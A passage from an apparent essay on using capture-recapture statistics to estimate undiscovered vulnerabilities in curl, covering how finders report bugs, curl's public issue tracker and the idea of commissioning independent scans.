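| Scans that found nothing | Keeps the record of effort complete |

The third row would require finders to change what they report. They normally leave out bugs that the project already knows about, which saves maintainers time but removes the overlap that capture-recapture depends on. A finder could send the known bugs in a separate file that nobody has to review. Someone would still have to match reports that describe the same underlying bug differently.

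No project can fill in the table for every search of its code. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) says that countless people and AIs probe curl every day and that the project cannot say for sure how many there are or who they are. A project can realistically keep complete records only for scans it commissions or joins, and only if the company running the scan discloses its model and budget.

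Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public issue tracker, where labels show its verdict on each report, including those it rejects. Outsiders can now recount the reports by their own criteria. But later finders can read the reports too, which makes their lists less independent. Stenberg also describes an "army" of AI-using researchers who search for similar mistakes as soon as curl announces a fix. For a real estimate, curl could commission several finders to scan the same release and publish their complete lists only after the last scan is finished.
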